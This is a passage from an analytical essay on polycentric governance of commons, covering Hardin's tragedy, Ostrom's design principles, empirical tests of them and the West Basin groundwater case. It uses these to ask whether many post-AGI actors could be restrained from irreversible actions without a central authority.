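# Polycentric Governance of Commons as an Alternative to Central Authority at Global Scale

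## The problem of restraining many powerful actors without a world government

Polycentric governance is rule by many formally independent decision centres that take account of one another and so work as a system. Villages, water districts and courts have governed forests, fisheries and groundwater in this way for generations. Political scientists who study these arrangements have asked whether similar ones could handle global problems.

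Irreversible actions, whose effects no one can undo on any timescale that matters, are a hard case for any such arrangement. If ten governments or companies can each take such an action, the problem is who can stop them. Inside a country the state can, because it has the power to tax, conscript and jail, but no body has those powers over states. The economist Scott Barrett therefore concludes, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that agreements between countries have to be self-enforcing, which means that the parties must find it in their interest both to keep the agreement and to punish those who break it.

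### Hardin's pasture

A common-pool resource is one where excluding users is costly and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Examples include fishing grounds, groundwater basins and the atmosphere as a place to put waste gases. The definition doesn't specify who owns the resource, a question that Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) insist on treating separately in *Revisiting the Commons*. The same lake can be government property, individual property, group property (held by a set of users who can keep others out) or open access, meaning that anyone may use it because nobody enforces rights to it. A commons is the resource together with its users and whatever rules they have.

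Much of the older pessimism about commons comes from treating all of them as open access. The classic statement is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), which uses a pasture as a model in an argument about population growth. Each herder who adds an animal receives all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the group's −1 loss from overgrazing.

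In a hypothetical example, ten herders share a pasture that is already full. One more cow earns its owner 100 but does 150 worth of damage to the grazing, split equally among all ten. The owner gains 100 and loses 15, so is 85 better off, while the other nine lose 15 each. Every herder has the same incentive, so all ten add a cow, and each ends up 50 worse off than if nobody had. More generally, if a cow brings its owner *b* and does damage *c*, and *n* herders share the pasture, adding the cow benefits the owner when *c* < *nb* but harms the group when *c* > *b*. When *c* is between *b* and *nb*, self-interested herders will each add a cow, though all would be better off if none did. If a cow earns its owner 100, that range is 100 to 1,000 with ten herders and 100 to 100,000 with a thousand.

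Resource economists had reached a similar result for fisheries in the 1950s. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) describes the Gordon-Schaefer model, in which open access leads to more fishing than would maximize either profit or the sustainable catch, because each fisher considers only the costs of their own effort.

Hardin did not think that appeals to conscience could help. He argued that people who respond to them lose ground to people who ignore them, so restraint becomes less common over time. He proposed private property for resources that people can fence, and coercive laws or taxes for those they cannot, such as air and flowing water. The article's best-known recommendation, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", does not specify who does the coercing, and it fits a village assembly that fines its own members about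 as well as it fits a ministry. Many readers nevertheless took the article as presenting a choice between the market and the state, and some used it to justify central control of every common-pool resource.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, became known for arguing that the users of a shared resource can make and enforce rules for themselves, as an alternative to state control or private ownership. Ostrom and colleagues compare the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia and China had both imposed state collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let herders keep their group property and move with the seasons. About three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian part was degraded and more than a third in the Chinese part, compared with a tenth in the Mongolian part. The three areas surely differed in other ways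 too, so the comparison cannot establish that group property is generally better, and the same review finds that no single property regime works for every resource. But the comparison is evidence against the view that only the state or a private owner can prevent ruin.

Hardin partly qualified his argument decades later in an encyclopedia article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which predicts ruin for an "unmanaged" commons and mentions English pastures that survived because custom limited each herder to a fixed number of animals. The remaining dispute is over when users manage to impose such limits. Dietz and colleagues think the weak point of the original argument is its assumption that users care only for themselves and lack communication, trust and the means to make binding agreements. The tragedy does occur where those assumptions hold, but Ostrom's eight design principles describe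 features she found in long-lasting self-governed commons, where they do not.

### Many centres of decision

The idea of polycentric government came from a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the 1950s saw organised chaos in metropolitan areas with dozens of overlapping counties, cities and special districts, and proposed merging each area's governments into one. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that the reformers had not checked whether the pattern was a polycentric political system, with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Observation is needed to tell whether such centres form a system, which they do to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to some common mechanism to settle conflicts.

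The wording of that last condition matters for the global case. Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, quotes the 1961 text as "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", while a later reprint has "mediating mechanisms". Under the first wording, a polycentric order can include a central court, as long as the court does not run everything else. Polycentric governance therefore allows some central bodies but rules out a central authority in the strict sense, one body that makes and enforces the final rules for everyone.

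Ostrom applied the idea of polycentric governance to climate change. An enforceable global treaty would take a long time, and waiting for one could bring on disaster. Meanwhile, cities, firms and households can cut emissions for reasons of their own, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air, and these cuts add up. Ostrom regarded global efforts as a necessary part of the long-term solution but objected to relying on them alone.

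### Singletons, multipolar worlds and the long reflection

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite arrangement a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A world government would be one example and a sufficiently powerful machine another. Bostrom also counts a single moral code that spreads everywhere because following it is in each agent's interest. Under a definition that broad, a polycentric order that never failed might itself be a singleton, leaving little to compare. The comparison that matters is between an order with a central authority and one without.

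In a multipolar world, several independent powers exist and none can overrule the rest. Bostrom suspects that some problems, such as arms races, may have no solution in such a world. The powers considered here are post-AGI (artificial general intelligence) actors, meaning states, firms, groups or AI systems that command AI at or above human level across most tasks. The research group AI Impacts (2016) argued that whoever controls the first AI far beyond human ability might shape the world to their preferences, and that rivals who expect this will be tempted to race.

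The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what to value. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes it the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of destroying its future is low and stays low. It then has "room to breathe", in Ord's words quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, and can consider without hurry what it really wants. It sets about achieving its potential only after that. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for such a pause because earlier societies held as common sense views that now seem horrifying. *Quotes about the long reflection* reports that he thinks it extremely likely that our society also holds views that will seem horrifying later. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* cites proposed lengths from thousands to millions of years.

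Such a period requires restraint from everyone able to end it. Suppose nine of ten powers agree to leave the resources of space alone until humanity has decided what to do with them, but the tenth sends out probes that claim whatever they reach. Humanity then loses the choice even though the nine kept their promise. Bostrom lists this sort of colonisation race among the problems a singleton might solve.

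### Sums, maximums and minimums

A future that stays open is not quite a common-pool resource. It is closer to a public good, something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can shut anyone out. Barrett thinks that the similarities between international commons and public goods probably matter more than the differences, since free-riding undermines both. What does matter a great deal is how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually assumed a simple sum, and added two other rules: the amount available may equal the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, whose classification AI Impacts reproduces, also has a category for mutual restraint, where the good consists in countries not doing something. (A fifth category,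 coordination on common standards, is of little concern here.)

| Type of problem | What fixes the outcome | Example | If nine of ten equal actors comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Most of the benefit arrives |
| Best single effort | The largest contribution | Deflecting an asteroid | Nothing is lost, so long as one capable actor does the work |
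| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | The disease survives |
| Mutual restraint | Whether everyone abstains | Non-use of nuclear weapons | It depends on how much one breach destroys |

Hardin's pasture belongs in the first row. If nine of the ten herders hold back and one adds a cow, the pasture suffers 150 of damage instead of 1,500. Small holdouts matter little in problems of this type. Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of Barrett's work, remarks that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate whatever they do. A single cheat can still ruin a pasture, but more slowly. Econlib's article describes how the honest herders see that they are losing out and start to cheat as well. Meanwhile, the herders can fine the offender or change the rules.

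Preventing an irreversible action follows the weakest-link rule, in which the outcome depends on the least restrained actor and the others' good behaviour cannot make up for it. If nine actors each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of taking the fatal step, a tenth has a one in 20 chance, and all act independently, the probability that nobody acts within twenty years is about 35 percent. Making the nine perfectly safe raises it to 36 percent, while reducing the tenth actor's annual risk to one in 100 raises it to 80 percent. Every actor adds to the total risk, so any improvement helps a little, but the total can never fall below the risk from the worst actor.

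Long periods make the standard much stricter. *What is existential security*, a forum post, explains that risk must stay low as well as become low, because even a small constant yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. If ten actors posed equal risks, a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 years would require each to keep its risk to about one in ten million per year.

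This also limits how far two common arguments for polycentric governance apply here. Ostrom's climate argument relies on local efforts adding up, but restraint by nine actors doesn't make up for a tenth actor's lack of it. Ostrom and colleagues also argue that having many parallel regimes, each learning by trial and error, makes it much less likely that a whole region loses all its resources at once. That argument is good when an error damages only one regime's forest or fishery, but it fails when an error affects everyone.

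Hirshleifer found that people under-supply weakest-link goods less than predicted by the standard theory, in which supply is the sum of contributions. Each contributor has a veto, so nobody can slack and still expect to enjoy the result. In Barrett's analysis of disease eradication, this depends on whether the last infected country would gain by eliminating the disease once all others have done so. If it would, the countries face a coordination problem and need mainly assurance and help. If it wouldn't, they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the others do, and someone has to enforce the agreement.

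Smallpox seems to have been the easier kind of problem. Eradication cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year, and rich and poor countries both gained a lot. Even so, Barrett quotes historians of the campaign who thought it nearly failed. Some poor countries could not have eliminated the disease without outside money, and civil war could have blocked the work.

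Whether post-AGI actors could restrain one another without a central authority depends partly on which of the two games they are playing. If every actor prefers a world in which all hold back to one in which it alone breaks out, trust and good information might be enough. If some expect to win permanently by moving first, assurance that the others are holding back only shows them that they have an opportunity. The nuclear taboo gives some support to the first possibility. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and AI Impacts, following Barrett, notes that some states held back when use would have brought a military advantage. But a nuclear attack is hard to hide, invites retaliation, and would not usually give the attacker lasting control of the world.

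### The claim and what would count as evidence

The claim is that independent authorities could keep every post-AGI actor from taking irreversible actions throughout a long reflection. These authorities would be linked by shared rules, monitoring and sanctions, with no central authority above them.

The best evidence for polycentric governance would be cases in which parties with no authority above them enforced a limit on every member able to exceed it, including the strongest and the least willing, where the resource could not have recovered from a breach. Cases in which they saw a breach coming and prevented it would be stronger evidence than cases in which they punished one effectively afterwards.

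The claim that many powerful actors can be restrained without a world government would lose support if successful commons turned out to depend on conditions that an irreversible action removes: damage that stays local, offenders too weak to do much harm, and a second chance after the first offence. It would also lose support if these commons turned out to depend on a state. If a fishing village keeps order because national courts will uphold its fines, its success is evidence that local rule works under a state, but much weaker evidence that it would work without one.

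A poor record for polycentric governance would not settle the matter in favor of central authority, because a central authority would first have to come into existence, and then someone would have to keep it in check. Hardin, who wanted more coercion, raised this second problem about the officials who would apply it, citing the old Roman question of who watches the watchers.

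## How local commons govern themselves and how often they succeed

In the late 1980s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues read and coded many case studies of shared forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems to find which rules distinguished the commons that had lasted from those that had collapsed. Ostrom (2008), in *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions*, recalls spending weeks on the cases without finding any such rules, because the successful groups divided their water, grass and timber in quite different ways. She then looked for more general regularities and arrived at eight design principles, though the farmers and herders themselves had probably never thought in such terms. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, called the principles speculative and did not claim that they were necessary for success.

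Two of her oldest cases show how the principles work. Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied, is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families there own their gardens, grainfields and hay meadows, but the village holds the high summer pasture, the forests and the stony waste land in common. In 1483, residents founded an association to regulate these lands. The huerta of Valencia is an irrigated plain of 16,000 hectares in eastern Spain. Most of its farms are smaller than one hectare, and they depend on canals from the river Turia, whose flow varies greatly from year to year. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met at a monastery to approve written rules. Some of the region's water customs predate the Christian conquest of 1238.

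### The eight principles

A commons needs clear boundaries around both the resource and the group entitled to use it. Under Törbel's 1483 articles, an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture or forest, and the existing residents decided whom to admit. In Valencia the right to water belongs to particular plots of land. People who limit their own use want to know that they are not saving grass or water for strangers. With clear boundaries, they have some assurance of this and know whose cooperation they depend on, though members can still overuse what they share.

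Rules also have to suit the place, and what people receive should match what they put in. A Törbel rule of 1517, which Netting found still in force in the 1970s, forbids citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. Hardin's herder lost almost nothing by adding a cow, but a herder in Törbel needs another winter's hay for it, which limits the herd to what the valley's meadows can support. Owners also contribute labour to maintain the pasture, usually in proportion to their cattle. In Valencia, farms receive water in a fixed order. Each farmer may take as much as his crops need on his turn, provided he wastes none, and in an extreme drought the crops in greatest need get water first. Ostrom connects this second principle with fairness, since people who contribute a lot and get little tend to stop obeying the rules.

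The third principle is that most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. All citizens of Törbel vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss the rules for the pasture and elect officials. Valencia's farmers elect the head of their canal, the syndic, every two or three years, and the syndic must own and farm land on that canal. People who make their own rules can learn from experience which ones they are able to enforce, so they can avoid rules that are expensive to police. (This works only if the meetings are not a cover for decisions by a local elite.)

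The fourth principle is that somebody monitors how the resource is used, and that the monitors are users themselves or accountable to the users. Monitoring takes little extra effort in both places because it is largely a by-product of using the resource. Herdsmen in Törbel count the cows as they arrive on the mountain. The count determines how much cheese each family gets at the end of the season, so an owner who hid a cow would lose that cow's share. In Valencia, the farmer who is next in line waits by his gate and can see whether his neighbour is taking too long. Paid ditch-riders also patrol the canals, but they answer to the syndic, who answers to the farmers.

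Sanctions start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. This fifth principle surprised Ostrom, who had spent fifteen years studying the police and knew the economic argument that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the crime. In Castellón, a huerta organised much like Valencia's, fifteenth-century fines were a few pennies at most. Such a fine barely reduces what a thief gains, but the offender learns from it that someone was watching, and everyone else learns that offenders get caught. A harsh penalty might only antagonise a farmer who normally obeys but took water in a bad week.

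Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Valencia's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside a door of the cathedral. The syndics question the parties without lawyers and decide at once. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. Even simple rules need interpreting. If each irrigator must send one person for a day to clean the canal, someone has to decide whether a child of nine counts. If some families send children and nobody objects, the others will soon stop sending their strongest workers.

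The seventh principle is that outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. In Switzerland the village, the canton and the federation all accept the associations that run the alpine pastures. Groups without this recognition have sometimes lasted a long time, but Ostrom found that they had to rely almost entirely on unanimity to change their rules, because anyone they outvoted could go to the authorities and threaten the whole arrangement.

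Finally, where the resource is part of a larger system, the institutions are nested, with smaller governing bodies inside larger ones. In Valencia, the irrigators on each of seven canals elect their own officers and run their own affairs. The seven syndics, one from each canal, meet to decide matters that affect all the canals, such as when to start low-water procedures.

### Why people keep the rules

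None of this explains why anyone would do the work of writing rules and monitoring. Both benefit every member, including those who didn't help. By the same logic, people who cannot cooperate over a pasture should be unable to cooperate in guarding it. In Ostrom's long-lived cases, no outside authority was present enough to enforce the rules from day to day, so users must have been solving this problem themselves.

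Ostrom's explanation draws on the political scientist Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. Most people pay their taxes without anyone forcing them, though they know that the state can punish evaders, and they keep paying as long as they believe that others pay too. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. Herders and irrigators make a similar commitment to follow the rules, except in dire emergencies, if the others do the same. This gives them a private reason to monitor. A farmer who walks along the canal and finds no cheating learns that it is safe to keep obeying the rules. Some monitors also receive direct rewards, such as the Törbel official who fines people for exceeding their quota of cows and keeps half the money.

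A commons can survive imperfect compliance of this kind. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone stole from the common forest at night, and almost everyone knew about it. Margaret McKean, whose fieldwork Ostrom draws on, reports that inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy. The villagers took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. Simple models of repeated games, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good, would have predicted its collapse.

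Another Japanese village, Shiwa, faced a problem closer to that of irreversible actions. During a severe drought, one broken dike could have greatly harmed the other farmers, and the guards were as tempted to steal water as anyone else. All the adult men therefore patrolled the dikes together every night. Ostrom accepts that full compliance is essential in such situations. The villagers achieved it by watching one another, which was possible partly because a thief had to go to a particular dike in person. It was also possible because they had to keep it up only until the drought ended, whereas a long reflection might last for thousands of years.

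### Commons that failed

Ostrom compared successful commons with failed ones, because the principles could not explain success if both had the same features. In the Bay of Izmir in Turkey, about 1,800 fishers with different boats and equipment competed for the same fish in 1983. They had several cooperatives, but each represented only one faction, and the factions had no shared body in which to agree on rules for everyone. At Bodrum, further south, the state did not enforce its ban on trawlers near the shore, and it helped finance new trawlers. A local cooperative there had disappeared by 1983.

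The fishers of Mawelle, a village in Sri Lanka, were good at making rules for sharing their fishery but could not limit the number of nets. They fished from the beach with nets half a mile long, and only two could operate at once. An elaborate rotation gave every net a fair turn at the better launching site and at dawn, when catches were largest. The anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there for two years and never saw a dispute about the order of the nets, although three men were murdered in the village during that time. But the number of nets grew from 32 in 1933 to 71 in 1945 and about 100 by 1971, when 20 to 30 would have been enough and the average net went into the water only seven times a year. This excess wasted most of what the fishery could have earned the village. National law had fixed the number of nets at the 1933 level, and some fishers asked officials to enforce the limit,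 but others persuaded them not to.

Groundwater users in the Mojave region of California had more legal power to organise themselves than the fishers. Users around Los Angeles had negotiated limits on pumping basin by basin. The Mojave Water Agency instead went to court in 1966 to settle water rights across a vast region of many basins, working mainly with the largest pumpers. The parties disagreed about whether the region was one basin or several and whether all of it was being overused. After recall elections and much bitterness, the agency suspended the case in 1974. The failure is as much evidence against a single region-wide solution as against self-government. It also suggests that users struggle to agree on limits when they disagree about the danger, which would be a serious problem with a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen.

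### The test on 77 cases

Ostrom chose her long-lived commons because they had lasted, so they cannot show how well the principles predict success elsewhere. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) provided a larger test by rating how far 91 studies published after Ostrom's book supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average rating was 3.73. Nine theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, and the empirical ones were considerably more favourable.

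The more informative part of the analysis uses 77 cases from the detailed studies. Cox and colleagues coded a case as a success if the original study reported successful long-term environmental management, and as a failure if it reported a clear breakdown. They left ambiguous outcomes blank. They split three of the eight principles into two parts, then recorded whether each principle or part was present, absent or not mentioned. Phi measures the association between having a principle and succeeding, where zero means no association and one means a perfect match.

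| Design principle | Present in successes | Present in failures | Published phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries of the user group | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 0.31 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 0.74 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.63 |
| Users take part in changing rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.47 |
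| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 0.59 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 0.43 |
| Right to organise recognised | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.31 |
| Nested institutions | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.26 |

Accountable monitors have the strongest published association with success. Almost all the successes had them, and only one of nine failures did. Having monitors at all, accountable or not, is a weaker sign of success, because more than a third of the failures had them. Graduated sanctions are moderately associated with success. Nested institutions have the weakest association, the only one not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.065). Nearly two-thirds of the failed commons had them.

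Two of the published phi values do not match the counts printed beside them. Calculated from those counts, phi is 0.63 for rules that fit local conditions and 0.82 for benefits in proportion to contributions. The second value would put proportionality slightly ahead of accountable monitors, but the difference is too small to mean much because only 22 cases had usable information on proportionality and 38 on accountable monitors.

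### How far to trust the numbers

Missing information is a problem throughout. When a study did not mention a principle, Cox and colleagues excluded that study from the calculation for that principle, so the figure for graduated sanctions comes from 36 cases, fewer than half of the total. If researchers tend to describe the monitors when a commons is doing well and ignore them otherwise, the associations will look stronger than they are. Cox and colleagues also relied on the original studies' judgments of which principles were present and which commons had succeeded, and they did not have a second person code every case independently.

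The direction of causation is also uncertain. A study of 95 community forests in India by Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, probably because villagers hire guards once their forest is already in trouble. But an earlier study of forest councils in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, found that forests did better when guards worked more months of the year. Who employs the guards may explain some of this difference. Cox and colleagues describe one Nepalese forest where local households paid and supervised the guards, and another where the local authorities paid them, users had no say, and people were starting to take too much timber. Two cases prove little, but they fit the pattern in the table.

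Araral criticised the analysis in an article on Ostrom and Hardin. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold replied in *Design principles in commons science* (2016). They dispute some of the facts but concede several important points, including that interdependent variables are hard to untangle and that the research had lumped different outcomes together. For example, a village might preserve its forest while its members fight over who gets the wood, and it is not obvious that this should count as a success.

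Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, tried to deal with both problems. They recoded 69 of the same cases, with three coders per case, and used a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that its users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. Of the 69 cases, 39 (57 percent) succeeded. The cases were not chosen at random, and groups that fell apart before any researcher arrived are unlikely to be among them, so this figure does not estimate how often commons succeed in general.

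Successful cases had on average 8.7 of the eleven principles and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Every case with ten or eleven succeeded. Baggio and colleagues conclude that the principles work in combination and that none is enough alone. That seems right, and it fits Ostrom's account, in which fair rules make people willing to comply and monitoring assures them that others are complying. But the evidence for any particular combination is limited, because only 27 cases had complete information. The gaps are especially bad for fisheries, where 12 of the 20 cases lacked any information on graduated sanctions. Trust could also explain the result, since a group whose members already trust one another may find it easy both to adopt ten principles and to look after its forest. If so, the same ten principles might achieve much less in a group without trust.

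### Farmers, governments and laboratories

Irrigation in Nepal allows a more direct comparison between local and central control. Ostrom and colleagues compare 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones by cropping intensity, which is 100 percent when farmers use all the land for one season a year and 300 percent when they use it for three. At the head of the canals, where water is easiest to get, intensity averaged 246 percent in farmer-owned systems and 208 percent in government-owned ones. At the tail, it was 237 and 182 percent. The drop from head to tail was therefore 9 percentage points in farmer-owned systems and 26 in government-owned ones, which suggests that the farmers were better at stopping upstream users from taking too much water.

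The government's systems were better engineered, with headworks of concrete and steel instead of mud, stone and trees. After controlling for system size, the slope of the land, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water, government ownership and modern headworks were each associated with less water reaching the tail end of the system. One government project, Chiregad, replaced five farmer-owned systems. Its designers ignored the farmers' existing rules, and it never consistently supplied more than two of the villages those systems had served. Ownership was not randomly assigned, so the sites may have differed in ways that the controls missed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that central control is less risky than local control.

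Experiments are better at isolating causes. The standard model of a one-off commons problem assumes that players choose separately and nobody can enforce a promise, and it predicts that nobody cooperates. Ostrom and the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker tested this situation in the laboratory with real payments. Participants who chose anonymously and could not communicate overused the resource, much as Hardin would have expected, but the prediction failed when participants could talk face to face. Ostrom and colleagues note that it also fails in experiments where people can punish one another or make new rules.

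These results matter because talk alone is supposed to be worthless when nobody has to keep their word. But a participant who breaks a promise in a laboratory gains some money at the others' expense, and the game goes on, with no way for anyone to win it permanently.

### From villages to larger systems

The users in Ostrom's long-lived commons were in some ways unusually well placed to cooperate. Their populations were stable, and they expected their children to farm the same land. They did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Singleton and Taylor, two critics whom Cox and colleagues discuss, argue that the key feature these communities shared was their members' vulnerability to one another, which explains why they were able to adopt the principles at all. For example, a Valencian farmer who steals water this week still needs his neighbours not to steal it next week. If Singleton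 and Taylor are right, the evidence from these commons does not apply to an actor powerful enough to do without the others, however well designed the rules are.

It is also unclear whether the principles apply to large systems that are not run by communities. Cox and colleagues did not analyse such systems and say they cannot settle the question. They think several principles could plausibly apply, including proportional costs and benefits, dispute settlement and nesting. Other scholars, such as the political scientist Oran Young, doubt it.

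Scaling up local self-government relies heavily on nesting, because a village assembly cannot include the whole world's population. Nesting has the weakest support of any principle in the table, but this does not show that it fails. Ostrom proposed it only for resources that belong to larger systems. A small, isolated pasture can do well without it, and such cases would lower the association in a sample of community-run commons. The 77 cases do not provide a good test of whether linking many local groups together works.

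## How independent authorities are linked into one system

Authorities in one place form a system only if some process connects them. *Polycentricity in Global Governance* (McGinnis 2016) distinguishes the structure of such an arrangement, the process that connects its parts, and the results. McGinnis calls the structure alone, several partly autonomous authorities with overlapping jurisdictions, fragmented governance. It becomes proto-polycentric when the authorities adjust to one another, through competition as well as cooperation, and people can easily set up new bodies. He calls a system polycentric only if this adjustment produces an overall order that works well at both small and large scales.

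Under that definition, a polycentric system cannot fail, so its good results are not evidence that polycentric governance works. The looser 1961 definition requires only that the centres take one another into account, so whether such a system works can be tested. Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby have proposed conditions that help a polycentric system function, including rules that apply to all the centres, links through which the centres can deliberate and learn, accountability, and ways to resolve conflicts.

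Suppose two towns pump from the same aquifer. They might adjust to each other without any agreement, for example if one drills its next well farther from the other's. They might sign a contract in which one pays the other to pump less. If they have a dispute, they might go to a court that neither controls. If refilling the aquifer costs more than either can afford, they might create a larger district for that job alone, with the power to tax both. Elinor Ostrom's 1965 dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship*, studies water users near Los Angeles who combined negotiation, litigation and new districts in this way.

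### The pumping race

West Basin is an aquifer under 170 square miles of the Los Angeles County coast. Its natural supply of fresh water flows underground from the neighbouring Central Basin. By the early 1950s this inflow was about 25,000 acre-feet a year, while users pumped more than 90,000. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) *Dividing the Waters* (Blomquist 1992) recounts that the water table fell below sea level and seawater began to fill the basin. Along the western shore, the salt front moved inland about 1,100 feet a year from 1950 to 1956.

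The pumpers had much the same incentives as Hardin's herders. In her dissertation, quoted by Erik Nordman, Ostrom described their basic rule as "take what you can get and keep what you can".

The prospect of regulation made the race to pump water worse in Central Basin. A court had recently divided rights to the nearby Raymond Basin's water according to each user's past pumping. Central Basin's users concluded that whoever pumped more now might receive a larger right later, so they pumped as much as they could use. The yearly overdraft, the amount by which pumping exceeds replenishment, rose from about 12,000 acre-feet in 1945 to 149,000 in 1960, though the growth of the suburbs also contributed.

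### From lawsuit to agreement

Users near the coast noticed the salt first. Many inland users only had to pump from slightly deeper, so they had less reason to act. In 1942 an engineer from the coastal city of Manhattan Beach invited other cities to discuss the problem, but nobody responded. A committee of users published a report on the overdraft in 1945, and the West Basin Water Association formed the next year. The association relied on its members to declare how much they pumped and set both their dues and their votes in proportion, so a member could not lower its dues by under-reporting without losing votes, or gain votes by over-reporting without paying more.

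Meanwhile, two water companies and the city of Torrance had sued the other pumpers in October 1945 to make a court define and limit everyone's rights. The case grew to about 500 parties. The judge asked the state's Division of Water Resources to establish the facts, and in 1952 the division recommended cutting total pumping to 30,000 acre-feet a year, a reduction of two-thirds. The recommendation alarmed most of the large pumpers, who used the association to negotiate a smaller cut.

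Their interim agreement required a 25 percent cut. Nobody wanted to cut back alone, so the agreement would take effect only if users with 70 percent of the rights signed. By February 1955, fifty users with more than 80 percent of the rights had signed, and the judge ordered them to comply. He also appointed the Division of Water Resources as watermaster, the official who records what each party pumps and reports on compliance. After the first full year, the water table had risen by 5 to 15 feet in the southern parts of the basin.

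A conditional promise of this kind makes a prisoners' dilemma easier to solve, because a user who signs risks nothing unless enough others sign too. West Basin had many parties, but the promise was easier to arrange because 19 large producers accounted for 84 percent of the pumping in 1950. It doesn't remove the temptation to stay out while others sign, and the inland city of Hawthorne never signed. The West Basin agreement could work with almost a fifth of the rights left out, but an agreement to prevent irreversible actions could not leave out that large a share.

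The arrangement nearly collapsed in 1957, when the judge discovered that he owned stock in one of the parties and disqualified himself, which voided all his orders. A new judge had reinstated them by the end of July 1958. Pumping stayed at about 67,000 acre-feet in both years, so the users apparently kept to their limits without an order in force. This is only weak evidence that they could have managed without a court, because the figures look rounded and everyone had reason to expect that another judge would take over.

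The final judgment, issued in August 1961, followed the parties' negotiated settlement in every detail and gave 99 of them transferable rights totaling 64,064 acre-feet a year. Hawthorne appealed, lost in 1964, and had to reduce its pumping like everyone else. Holding out had saved it some money on imported water, but the water table beneath the city had dropped, and Hawthorne ended up with the highest pumping costs in the basin.

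### A larger district for a larger problem

The new limit was still about twice West Basin's natural supply, and that supply was shrinking. West Basin's water table was recovering as its users limited their pumping, while Central Basin's was falling as users there, upstream, pumped more. Less water therefore flowed from Central Basin into West Basin. The inflow dropped from about 30,700 acre-feet in 1947–48 to 18,000 in 1955–56, and by 1958 some water was flowing the other way.

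No existing body both covered the same area as the two basins and had the power to tax pumping. The users' associations persuaded the state legislature to allow one, and in 1959 voters approved the Central and West Basin Water Replenishment District by four to one. The district taxes pumping, an idea that came from Orange County, and uses the money to buy water that Los Angeles County lets sink into the ground in Central Basin. It also buys water that the county injects through wells near the coast, where it forms an underground ridge of fresh water that keeps out seawater.

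| Body | Main task in West Basin |
|---|---|
| West Basin Water Association | Gives users a place to share information and negotiate |
| Superior Court | Makes the negotiated limits binding, including on users outside the association |
| State water department, as watermaster | Records pumping and reports violations |
| Replenishment district | Taxes pumping in both basins and buys water |
| Los Angeles County | Runs the spreading grounds and the coastal wells |
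| Metropolitan Water District | Imports water from outside the region |

The system has worked well in several respects. In *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, Blomquist (1992) found that no user had ever been penalized for breaking the rules in the seven basins in the region that users brought under control. In the eighth, the Mojave, the attempt to settle rights failed. But West Basin's coastal barrier was built late, and it trapped about 600,000 acre-feet of seawater on the inland side, roughly a fifth of the basin's usable storage.

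The users could also buy imported water to replace what they stopped pumping. Between 1954 and 1956, as the interim agreement took effect, pumping fell by about 19,000 acre-feet a year and imports, some of them from the Colorado River, rose by 28,000. An actor that gives up a unique chance to gain lasting control of the world would have no comparable substitute to buy.

### Many police departments

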